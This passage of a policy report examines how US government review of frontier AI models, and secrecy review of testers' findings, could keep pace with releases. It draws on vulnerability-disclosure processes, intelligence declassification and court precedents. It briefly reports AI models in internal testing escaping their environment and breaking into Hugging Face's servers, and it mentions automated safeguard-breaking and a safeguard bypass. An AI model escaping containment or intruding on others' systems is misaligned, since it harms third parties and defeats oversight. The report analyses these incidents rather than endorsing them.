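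Testers can save some time by using more computing power. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 700,000 hours on an A100 chip for automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. About 970 of these chips running continuously could do that in 30 days. CAISI's small budget might not cover testing on that scale. Anthropic has offered the government computing power for testing, which would help with the cost but make the testers more dependent on the company they are checking.

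Tests that need human experts are harder to speed up. The nuclear red-teaming of Claude took about a year, though officials could now apply the same method to a new model much faster. A 30-day review is therefore much better suited to repeating an established test than to investigating a danger nobody has measured.

An accident in July showed how long a difficult investigation can take. AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions. In its complaint, Protect Democracy puts the time from the incident to these reports at roughly six weeks and praises the speed. But a 30-day review that started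 with the incident would have ended before either report was ready.

The break-in happened during internal testing, and officials prefer to receive models that are almost ready for release. A model could therefore do serious damage inside the developer's own systems before the 30 days begin, and a longer window wouldn't remove that risk.

### Is 30 days too long?

The main argument for a shorter window is competition with China. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, a 30-day delay uses up roughly a seventh of the American lead, and 90 days would have used up more than 40%. But these figures measure the lead in customer access. American developers can keep working on the next model during the review, so their technical lead needn't shrink, and a constant delay doesn't accumulate across releases.

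The limits on employees' access weaken that reply, because developers now use their newest models to help build the next ones. When OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 internally, its average researcher got more than twice as much daily output from AI as at the peak for GPT-5.5. If most researchers lost a new model for 30 days, the review could also delay the model's successor. Axios didn't report how many employees would lose access, so the delay could be large or very small.

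A delay can also hurt defenders. OpenAI objected that the GPT-5.6 preview kept its best tools from many of the people who protect networks. The roughly 20 partners could use the time to find and repair flaws, but a small water company, for example, probably had no access. Attackers also had to wait. A delay helps most if the partners include the makers of widely used software, because their repairs can protect everyone else before the public release.

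CSIS doubted that the order would make much practical difference, since the leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. A 30-day review doesn't have to delay a release by 30 days if officials can do most of their work while the developer finishes its own safety tests. Overlapping the work this way is harder when officials ask for a nearly finished model, because the developer would have to complete most of its tests first or accept that the government's results might not apply to the final version.

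Uncertainty may be a bigger problem for developers than the length of the review. They can schedule a launch around a fixed 30-day review, but they can't plan for an order that arrives on a Friday evening and takes effect in 90 minutes. Anthropic asked for a "durable, transparent process" when Fable 5 returned, and OpenAI wanted one it could repeat for future models.

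## Secrecy procedures that work to short deadlines

Government and private bodies already handle some sensitive findings within days or weeks. Most of the procedures they use come from computer security, where anyone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell before an attacker finds it too.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When an American agency discovers a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maker, who will probably repair it, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Since 2010 the government has had a procedure for making this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" are the interests an agency has at stake. The VEP covers zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the maker doesn't know about and nobody has made public. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the VEP's charter, sets out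 the current steps.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the flaw and recommend disclosure or secrecy | Agency that found it | As soon as practicable |
| Notify the other agencies | Secretariat at the NSA | 1 business day |
| Agree or object | Agencies with a stake | 5 business days |
| Try to settle any disagreement | Experts from those agencies | 7 business days |
| Decide, by vote if necessary | Equities Review Board | Monthly meeting, or sooner if urgent |
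| Contest the decision | Any agency with a stake | 5 business days |
| Tell the maker | Agency that found the flaw | 7 business days, when possible |

If these limits run one after another, they total 25 business days, or five weeks, and waiting for the board's next meeting could add as much as a month. A case is quicker if the agencies agree from the start, because the board then only has to ratify their recommendation. It can be much slower if an agency contests the board's decision, because the dispute then goes to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, with no time limit. The flaw stays secret until the dispute is resolved.

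The board reconsiders each secret flaw once a year. If an agency finds that somebody is already exploiting one, discussions must start by the next business day. The board also has options short of full disclosure, such as telling some organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

The flaw in the water-plant example would fit this process well. The charter covers industrial control systems, and the Department of Commerce has a seat on the board. The board must consider how likely attackers are to find the flaw, and they probably will if a model that found it overnight goes on sale in three weeks. The tester might not need the board, because the charter exempts flaws found through security research if the finder intends to disclose them rapidly. But the VEP deals only with the pump software and has no step for deciding what to do about a commercial model that can discover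 such flaws.

Nobody outside the government knows how well agencies keep to these limits, because the public figures don't include review times. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* records that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. The board had kept ten of them secret in an earlier year. The intelligence agencies don't track how many of the 39 flaws the makers repaired.

Officials have said they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. If that rate held in 2023, when 29 new flaws were disclosed, the board kept at most about three others that year (29 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 32). An older Columbia University paper, *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, also put the number kept each year in single digits. The 90% figure excludes flaws that are exempt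 from review, including those an agency buys under a confidentiality agreement.

Agencies had a written procedure but didn't follow it. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed the flaws it held, and it did so internally. The government revived the process in 2014, the year it had to deny that the NSA had secretly exploited a serious flaw called Heartbleed.

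### Disclosure with a fixed limit

A private researcher who finds a software flaw can't order the maker to repair it, but she can set a date for publishing it. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, she tells the maker about the flaw privately and holds back the details while it prepares a repair. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, adds a fixed limit. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives the maker 90 days, after which the team publishes the details whether or not a repair is ready. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is seven days.

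Delay is useful in this arrangement because publishing too early can give attackers a working tool. In October 2026, six flaws in the Linux operating system became public. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that one came with a working method for taking full control of a machine before the developers had added a fix.

The delay helps only if someone uses it to fix the flaw. Before Project Zero existed, its researchers let makers choose the publication date for over a decade. Many repairs took more than six months, and some never came. The record since then is much better. In its updated FAQ, Project Zero (2019) counts 1,927 flaws between February 2015 and July 2025. Makers repaired 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day extension. The team published the remaining 60 without a repair.

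By comparison, the Pentagon met its deadline in fewer than a third of its reviews of GAO's drafts. The work is different, but so is the penalty for being late. If a software maker misses Project Zero's deadline, its customers hear about the flaw anyway, whereas GAO can't publish until the Pentagon finishes its security review, however late it is.

Waiting becomes riskier when other people are likely to find the same flaw. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an attacker finds it. Over 90 days, the chance is about 14% (1 − 0.95³). If the monthly chance rises to 30%, the 90-day chance is about 66%. Cutting the wait to 30 days would lower it to 30%, but users benefit only if the maker can finish the repair in that time.

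### How AI shortened the limits

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero announced that its limit would fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models help attackers find flaws faster and make it more likely that several people will find the same one. Attackers can also use a model to work out a flaw from its repair almost immediately. Project Zero has therefore stopped waiting 30 days after a repair to publish the details, a delay meant to give users time to install the repair. Silvanovich thinks the delay gave users a false sense of secrecy.

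The new rule delays some publications. If a maker repaired a flaw on day 47, Project Zero would previously have published the details on day 77, but now it waits until day 90. However, the team no longer has to negotiate dates or argue about whether a repair is good enough. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and Silvanovich wrote that the negotiations were becoming unmanageable.

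Software makers warned the team against cutting the limit immediately. Attackers would learn of flaws that makers couldn't yet fix, and some makers might stop trying to meet a deadline they were sure to miss. Government reviewers could also stop trying if a 30-day limit they already miss dropped to 10 days.

Project Zero had already begun announcing flaws before releasing their details. Since July 2025, it has named the affected product and the date the disclosure deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor. Willis (2025) explained that this alerts companies that build the product into their own products, without giving attackers technical help.

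Anthropic plans to shorten its limits sooner. Starting with reports made in January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the 90-day limit with 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days after a repair before publishing full technical details, a pause that Project Zero has abandoned. Silvanovich's argument seems stronger for open-source software, because anyone can see the repair, but the pause may still hold back attackers who lack the skill or tools to interpret it.

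The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have gone further with flaws found using AI. They repair these in public from the start and keep only the report and the attack details private. According to *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), the developers found that several researchers tend to report the same flaw, often on the same day, so secrecy would protect nobody.

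Some people in the industry don't want AI to set the pace. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argued for the software company Red Hat that speed can't replace a process based on people and trust. The backlog of repairs partly supports her. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws its models had found in open-source software, and it knew of repairs for 629. Some of the reports were only days old, so that share should rise. But outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic says human review limits the rate, and a shorter deadline doesn't provide more reviewers or programmers.

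Publishers can miss their own deadlines too. About three weeks after Anthropic launched its public list of flaws, the security company VulnCheck counted ten flaws that Anthropic still hadn't revealed after the 90-day limit.

The VEP's published deadlines still date from 2017. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, September 2026) argued that the process would have to change to deal with the large number of flaws found by AI. The government's main response so far is GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that coordinates software repairs but mostly doesn't order companies to make them. At its launch, the White House hadn't said which agency would run it from day to day (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Experts told Geller that the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide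 what to repair first (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

### Tearlines and joint advisories

Intelligence agencies can share part of a secret report without waiting for a review of the whole document. The writer restates the main points below a line in the same document, in wording that hides their source. The lower part is called a tearline because staff used to tear the page at that line. A 2012 directive requires American intelligence agencies to write tearlines for the widest practical readership. Many tearlines are still classified, so they help more with sharing among officials and allies than with publication.

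Tearlines save time because the report's writer knows which sentence would expose the source and can leave it out on the first day, while someone reviewing the report weeks later has to find it. The water-plant tester could write a tearline that told operators which controllers to disconnect without explaining how the attack works.

Government agencies use joint cybersecurity advisories to warn the public. On 25 November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. CISA published an alert three days later. On 1 December, the FBI, CISA, the NSA, the Environmental Protection Agency and Israel's cyber agency issued a joint advisory, so five agencies from two countries agreed on a text within six days of the attack.

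They had a familiar format to fill in, which covers how the attackers work and how to respond. The case was also easy because the hackers had already revealed the attack by leaving a message on the controller's screen, and operators could protect themselves by changing a default password and disconnecting the device from the internet.

Other advisories take much longer, even when they follow a familiar format. The NSA and its partners published their annual report on the most exploited flaws of 2023 on 12 November 2024, more than ten months after the year ended.

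AI testers already use this channel. In October 2026 the centre formerly called CAISI joined the NSA, CISA and others in publishing advice on preparing for incidents involving advanced AI (NSA, 2026). Such general advice is presumably much easier to clear for publication than a test result about a named company's model.

### Intelligence about Russia's invasion plans

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the American and British governments released an unusual amount of recent intelligence. American officials began briefing allies in November 2021. On 3 December the *Washington Post*, relying partly on an unclassified intelligence document, described a Russian plan involving up to 175,000 troops.

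More releases followed in the new year. On 14 January American officials said Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack it could blame on Ukraine. On 22 January the British government named a politician Russia was considering as Ukraine's next leader. On 3 February American officials described a Russian plan to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with actors playing mourners.

Officials later said that White House staff identified intelligence they wanted to use, and that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence worked with the agencies that had collected it to find wording that wouldn't expose a source. The public record doesn't show how long this took for each item. But several items concerned plans that Russia hadn't yet carried out, so a review of two or three months would have made them worthless. The invasion came 83 days after the *Post*'s report, slightly longer than the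 typical interval between flagship AI models.

The releases didn't prevent the war, but they probably made it harder for Russia to blame Ukraine for starting it, and they gave allies time to prepare sanctions. Officials published very little evidence. When a reporter asked for proof of the plan to film a fake attack, a State Department spokesman referred him to the government's statement. Some allies remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 and remained doubtful. A government that announces an AI finding without evidence could face the same doubts, although outsiders can test the claim once the model is public.

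### Which of these conditions carry over to AI

The people who handled these cases quickly were already assigned to that work. The VEP has a permanent secretariat and a named contact in each agency, and CISA publishes warnings all year. For AI, the TRAINS Taskforce already connects testers with experts from more than ten agencies. Keeping enough reviewers ready would be more expensive, because qualified people are scarce and findings are likely to arrive in bursts when developers release new models.

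A standard format for reporting software flaws should carry over fairly well to AI testing. Someone who reports a flaw in the Linux kernel must give the exact version, describe the impact and include a way to reproduce the problem. An AI tester could give the exact model, its tools, and the number of attempts and successes, as AISI's reports largely do. However, a program that triggers a software flaw usually works every time. A model may succeed only sometimes, as Claude Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower, so a reviewer would have to judge how much a 30% success rate matters.

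It would also be easy to name someone to decide when a finding can go to a software maker or to the public. The public rules don't identify anyone who must do this, although the NSA's director already decides which models are covered. Project Zero hardly needs such a person, because its deadline determines when a finding is published.

The deadline is harder to copy. Project Zero can publish automatically because the maker has usually repaired the flaw by then. With an AI finding, this depends on what the tester found:

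| Finding | Who can use the delay | When waiting stops being useful |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the pump software | The software's maker and the plants | When the plants have installed the repair |
| A way around the model's safeguards | The developer, if it controls access to the model | When the developer has blocked it |
| The model's general ability to find such flaws | Defenders, who can strengthen their systems | No clear date |

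The first two are close to ordinary software flaws, and a fixed limit could work for them. Anthropic took 19 days to restore Claude Fable 5 with a repaired safeguard. A bypass may also work on several companies' models, and Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed that developers tell one another about such risks and how to reduce them. These measures don't help once a model's weights have been published.

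A model's general ability often can't be patched. The developer can restrict access to the model or train it to refuse, but removing the ability might make the model worse at ordinary programming. The closest case in Project Zero's record is probably Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer chips that many companies had to work around. Project Zero held back the details for 216 days, or almost three typical release intervals.

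Keeping a general ability secret indefinitely wouldn't help much either, because other developers soon catch up, as OpenAI did after Mythos Preview. A deadline still makes sense for these findings, but the reason is that others will discover the same thing, whether or not anyone has fixed anything.

Testers also couldn't always safely copy Project Zero's early announcements. People already assume that a web browser has undiscovered flaws, so confirming that one exists reveals little. But if testers announced that they had found something serious in a named model, attackers would learn which model to try.

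Attention from senior leaders was probably the main reason the Ukraine releases happened so quickly, and it would be the hardest condition to reproduce. The president wanted the information out, and the officials who could approve its release were all working on the same crisis. Leaders can't give that much attention to every finding about every new flagship model.

Involving leaders can also slow things down, as the Pentagon found with GAO's reports. Leaders seem to speed up a release when they want it and delay it when their approval is just a routine step. The VEP avoids some of this delay by sending only contested decisions to the National Security Council. The secrets released in 2022 embarrassed Russia, but a report that an American company's newest model can shut down water plants might embarrass the officials who had just reviewed the model, and they would have less reason to hurry.

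## Proposals for bringing review and release into step

Most published proposals concern the official review of a model before its release, rather than the secrecy review of what testers write about it. Many of these remedies could work for both, though some would need a new law.

### Deadlines with release as the default

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) proposed a time limit for each model review. If officials hadn't decided by then, the developer could release the model. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, would also limit officials to five decisions: clear the model, clear it with conditions, allow a limited release, delay it for a set time to gather evidence, or restrict it under a named legal power. Officials would have to give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a different authority.

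If this rule applied to secrecy review, the water-plant tester could publish her article on day 31 unless an official had objected in writing. Reviewers currently face no penalty for being late, and the rule would address this, one of the main causes of delay.

Automatic publication could release a draft on day 31 that nobody has read. The Pentagon missed its deadline for more than half of the security reviews GAO counted, so automatic publication would have released those drafts before their reviews were finished. Some reviewers would presumably have worked faster, but others might have refused every draft on day 29 to be safe. Requiring written reasons for each refusal would discourage this, but it wouldn't help an understaffed office.

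A compromise would be to publish a late draft automatically only if it contains no details of an attack. Any other late draft could go to a named senior official, who would have, say, three days to decide. The tester's warning to plant operators would then come out on time even if her code was still under review.

### *Freedman v. Maryland*

American courts have already dealt with slow official review in a case about film censorship. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who managed a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state accepted that the censors would have approved the film, but a court convicted him. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), mainly because a film could wait months for a judge's ruling.

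The court allowed advance review but required the censor to approve a film within a short, fixed period or go to court to stop it. The censor had to prove that the film was unlawful, and the judge hearing the case had to decide promptly.

Mark and Scher expect similar rules to apply if Congress requires developers to get a licence before releasing an AI model. Drawing on *Freedman* and later cases, they say a licensing system needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and that the government must justify any refusal. A court might not insist on these safeguards if it thought the system was unrelated to the content of a model's output. But many safety tests assess the text a model produces, so Mark and Scher advise Congress to assume that free-speech law applies.

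Even a process that satisfies *Freedman* can be slow compared with the pace of AI releases. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied *Freedman* to FBI orders that banned companies from revealing that the bureau had asked for customer records. It suggested giving the company 10 days to object, the government 30 days to go to court, and the reviewing court 60 days to rule. The total of 100 days is longer than all but two of the 17 release intervals measured across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

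*Freedman* would probably not help the former tester. In *Edgar v. Haines*, the appeals court upheld a review system without binding deadlines because the authors had signed agreements to submit their work. A developer that needed a licence would not have signed such an agreement.

#### Writing the rules quickly enough

An agency that licensed AI models would also have to keep its own rules up to date. If a complex rule stayed open for public comment for 180 days, the longest period Mark and Scher mention, the comment period and the two White House reviews could take 360 days in total. That is almost five typical release intervals, not counting the time needed to write the rule.

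If the agency wanted to ask ten or more developers the same questions, it would also need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 because the 208 days leave out a final White House review of up to 60 days. They worry that the agency would have to repeat the process whenever it changed its safety requirements.

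They want Congress to exempt the agency from these procedures. Without an exemption, the agency could try to use the existing exception for emergencies. Courts accepted its use for a 2003 rule that let officials revoke the licences of pilots they considered a security risk. But a judge later struck down a federal mask mandate partly because the health agency had used the exception improperly. Exempting the agency would remove some protection against mistakes, because public comment gives outsiders a chance to spot a bad test before it becomes law.

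Congress could avoid some of this by writing the broad categories of danger into the law and letting the agency update the tests. De Mooy suggests a public screening threshold that officials would revise as the technology changes. Export rules have long worked this way. The government publishes limits on things like encryption key length but keeps its assessment methods secret.

### Classification guides written before testing

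Before testers produce any findings, officials could write a classification guide that sets out which kinds are secret. Under the guide, a model's name and overall score might be unclassified, but working attack code might be Secret until most plants have installed a repair. That would remove the wait of up to 30 days for another agency's decision.

The Pentagon has tried something similar. In February 2024, its generative AI task force was working on guidance for the military's use of these systems, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024). The task force's commander said he couldn't call the mission complete without it. However, guidance on using these systems wouldn't necessarily cover what testers discover about them.

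The guide could cover some unexpected discoveries by describing harms instead of skills. For example, it could include any method of shutting down a public water supply. Findings that still didn't fit would go to a named official, who would at least have fewer cases to handle because of the guide.

It would also need frequent revision. Agencies must review their classification guides at least once every five years, but a developer that released a flagship model every 75 days would release about 24 in that time.

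Advance rules can also eliminate referrals between agencies. A July notice from ISOO (2026) described a State Department policy that lets other agencies review the department's Confidential information from 2006 or earlier without referring it back. For AI findings, the cut-off could be much more recent. The NSA might, for instance, let other agencies publish general test scores for any model that its developer has replaced twice.

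### Standing reviewers and independent assessors

A permanent team of cleared AI specialists could start reviewing a finding the day it arrived, instead of waiting for a new colleague's clearance or for an expert in another agency. The Army has done this on a small scale by placing a records specialist inside its declassification office. In Federal News Network's *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records* (2026), an Army official called the closer working relationship "key" to modernising the office.

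To respond quickly, such a team would need spare capacity. If it receives 9.4 drafts a month, as in the earlier queue example with one report per flagship, it would need to be able to review about 12.4 a month to answer within ten days on average. Its members would then have nothing to review about a quarter of the time. To avoid wasting scarce expertise, they could use that time to repeat old tests on new models.

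OpenAI has proposed expanding CAISI into the government's main permanent body for evaluating frontier models, according to an article on longform.social. Its job would include coordinating with the national security agencies and certifying independent assessors. An analyst quoted in the article thought the plan would work only if CAISI had enough technical capacity, which is doubtful on a budget of $10 million a year.

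Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes using assessors who already have clearances. Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps set the secret standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. Government officials would still make the final decision.

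Liu concedes that adding another assessor would require more time and resources. She considers this manageable because the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That would save the months it takes to clear new employees and build protected rooms, but not the time it takes to hand over a model and discuss the results. The review might still fit into 30 days if the centres worked alongside the NSA, but it would take 44 days if they started after the NSA finished and took two weeks.

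The centres' independence would also have limits. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water company could then find out whether it qualified for early access to a model, even if the test results stayed secret.

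### Public summaries with secret annexes

De Mooy would keep technical findings secret where necessary, but disclose that a review took place, how long it lasted and how it ended. She wants the government to publish yearly figures on all three, send Congress an unclassified summary, and promptly announce any restriction and the reason for it. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general.

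For an individual finding, the tester would write the public summary and the secret annex at the same time, much as an intelligence officer writes a tearline. Reviewers could clear a one-page summary without first working through the code. AISI's public reports already resemble such summaries.

A summary is harder to write if the secret is the model's ability itself. A vague warning about "advanced AI models" would protect the secret, but operators might ignore it. The tester could instead leave out both the model and the method, and say only which equipment to disconnect.

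### Secrecy that expires and tests that repeat

Classification could lapse after, say, 90 days unless an official renewed it. Current rules let officials choose an early expiry date, so this wouldn't need a new law. The change wouldn't speed up the first review, but it would spare outsiders from requesting a finding's release and waiting a year or more for an answer.

Officials renew patent secrecy orders almost automatically, which is a discouraging precedent. Renewals could also overwhelm the reviewers. If they classified three findings a month and renewed every one each quarter, they would face about 12 renewal decisions a month after a year, and the number would keep growing. If they let half of the findings due for renewal lapse each time, the number would level off at about six a month.

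Officials would have less reason to renew secrecy automatically if each renewal required fresh evidence. They might have to show that the pump software was still unrepaired, or that no public model could already do the same thing. If neither was true, the secrecy would end.

An automatic retest could supply some of that evidence. Government testers could run a small set of cases on each successor model, as Iacono proposes for academics, starting with those the old model failed. Running the cases can take little work, but people still have to spend time checking that the model didn't cheat.

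Every retest also produces another result to review. Reviewers could reduce the work by approving a standard form once, so that later reports changed only the model's name, the date and the scores. That would work well for a slightly better score, but if a model completed an attack that every earlier model had failed, reviewers would have to assess the result from scratch.

### AI-assisted review

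Reviewers could also use AI to work faster. The best evidence comes from the State Department, which has to review its diplomatic cables before they become public after 25 years. In its first pilot, the department trained software on human decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then used it to sort more than 78,000 cables from 1997. Government Executive (2023) reported that the software agreed with human reviewers about 96% of the time and reduced the number of cables they had to read by up to 63%.

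For the 1998 cables, the software gave each one a score between 0 and 1. It marked those below 0.1 for release and those above 0.9 for withholding, and people read the rest. After checking a sample of its decisions, the team retrained it and checked again. Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, give the results:

| Check | Software's decision | Cables checked | Human agreement |
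|---|---|---|---|
| First | Release | 1,587 | 99.9% |
| First | Withhold | 1,427 | 86.9% |
| Second | Release | 2,037 | 99.5% |
| Second | Withhold | 405 | 58.1% |

Stehle and colleagues blame the 58.1% on reviewers who had misread the guidance, and say that reminding them of the policy solved the problem. People checked every cable that the software flagged for withholding. In all, they reviewed only 20% of the cables, and the yearly review took 20 weeks. The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that the software had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024.

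These figures are less reassuring than they look, because hardly any of the cables were still sensitive. The department withheld about 2% of them, so a program that released everything would have been right about 98% of the time. If human reviewers would have objected to 0.5% of the cables the software released, or about 0.4% of the whole batch, then the software would have released roughly one in six of the cables that needed protection (0.4 ÷ 2.4). This estimate is rough because it is based on about ten disagreements, and the humans may have been wrong in some of them.

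AI evaluation findings would probably be harder to sort than the cables, which were old, had a uniform format and came with thousands of past decisions to learn from. Few such decisions exist for AI findings, and the subject changes with every release. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, Gelbard and Hamilton tested software on a wider range of declassified government documents. Their best model recognised just over 70% of the Top Secret ones, and they warned that they had little training data.

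Software that shows the reasons for its decisions might be safer. ARLIS (2024), a University of Maryland laboratory working for the Pentagon, proposed a separate check for each rule in a declassification guide, so that a reviewer could see why the software had flagged a sentence. The software could apply simple rules using keyword lists, but a person would always have to help apply rules that depend on context.

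#### The Pentagon's new system

The Pentagon now wants to use AI for current secrets as well. On 5 October 2026 its deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a small trial of an Air Force system called ACME within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the single reference for all the Pentagon's original classification decisions, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reports that by 24 November the system was being introduced.

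A shared digital reference could help a reviewer quickly check whether a fact is already secret. The Air Force says the hundreds of officials who now make these decisions use antiquated software, which leads to outdated guides and frequent errors. But Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that AI might also make mistakes faster, and that a secret might spread before anyone noticed.

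Security rules limit which AI systems reviewers can use. In March, ISOO (2026) reminded agencies that staff may not enter classified information into a system that isn't approved to hold it. Reviewers may therefore have to wait for a secure version of a new model. Even then, the model could read a three-page article in seconds, but another agency might still take weeks to reply about it.

#### Harmless facts that reveal a secret together

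Reviewers also have to consider what a reader could work out by combining a draft with public facts. Intelligence officials call this the mosaic problem. *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) describes a 1987 White House message that the government released twice, with different parts blacked out. One version mentioned talks on Egypt's debts, and the other included a question about whether American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear-powered. Together with an old newspaper report, they suggested that the United States was offering debt relief in return for letting nuclear ships through the Suez Canal.

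AI findings that aren't secret individually could also reveal classified information when combined. Suppose officials publish every model's score on a hacking test, and companies reveal which of their models are covered. If a model that scored 58% isn't covered and one that scored 61% is, readers can estimate the classified threshold.

Rollings and Oard tested whether AI could prevent such guesses. They took 4,000 questions that a reader could answer by combining facts from Wikipedia, and asked each system which sentence to remove so that it could no longer find the answer. GPT-4o and Llama 3, two general-purpose models from 2024, did no better than chance. A system designed for this kind of question chose correctly in 94% of cases where removing one sentence could work.

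Newer models are probably better at choosing what to remove, but they are also better at working out what was removed. The reviewer must use today's tools, while an attacker can keep the published report and try again with next year's model.

### Reports from developers to agencies

Developers often find a dangerous capability before any official does, so requiring them to report it could save time at the start. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Nobody had challenged the order in court, but Mark and Scher doubt that it had a sound legal basis, since it relied on a law meant to secure supplies for national defence.

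A California law signed in September 2025 gave frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it put lives in imminent danger. It also required large developers to send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. De Mooy mentions a federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Department of Commerce to pass reports of serious incidents on to congressional leaders. These schemes mostly cover harm that has happened or nearly happened, so they might not cover a new ability discovered in a routine test.

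A developer that found the water-plant attack could warn the pump's manufacturer as well as the government, without waiting for anyone to decide whether the finding was classified. But because it would be reporting on its own product, it might convince itself that a worrying result didn't need reporting. Independent tests would still be needed to catch what it left out.

### Slowing releases until review is complete

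Congress could delay each model's release until officials had finished their review, rather than speed up the review. Mark and Scher support a licensing system in which developers would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, much as drug companies do with new medicines. They argue that governments usually regulate a technology after a disaster, which could be too late with a sufficiently powerful AI. This danger is clearest for a model with published weights, because nobody can recall it.

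In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted to stop training, while others thought the problems were fixable. If employees have such doubts, it seems reckless to release a model just because 30 days have passed.

But holding back a release leaves the model running inside the company. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July did so during internal testing. A developer can also use an unreleased model to build its successor. A long delay could therefore widen the gap between the AI that companies have and the AI that outsiders can study.

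Competition with China is again the usual objection. Holding a model back for 21 days of testing and a 74-day secrecy review would use up about 45% of the seven-month American lead. Mark and Scher reply that licensing could also protect that lead, since rivals can't copy a model they can't access.

Foreign models with published weights are a harder problem because an American law can't delay their release. If officials held an American model for longer than seven months, the public might first encounter its most dangerous abilities in a Chinese model whose safeguards anyone could remove. A shorter delay could still be useful if defenders used the time to repair their systems, but they would need access to the American model or at least a warning about what it could do.

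A compulsory delay would also need a new law, because the 2026 order doesn't authorise such a delay, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out. Mark and Scher think a licensing law could survive in court if it had the *Freedman* safeguards. They expect judges to be much stricter about a ban on publishing AI research, which the government could justify only by showing "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. Congress could therefore probably delay a model's release more easily than stop an independent researcher from writing about the model.

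Delaying a release makes most sense while officials are still testing the model, or while somebody is repairing a flaw the model has found. It makes much less sense once testing is over and the report is waiting for another agency's approval. By then officials know enough to decide about the release, and the plant operators need a warning whether or not the model is on sale.
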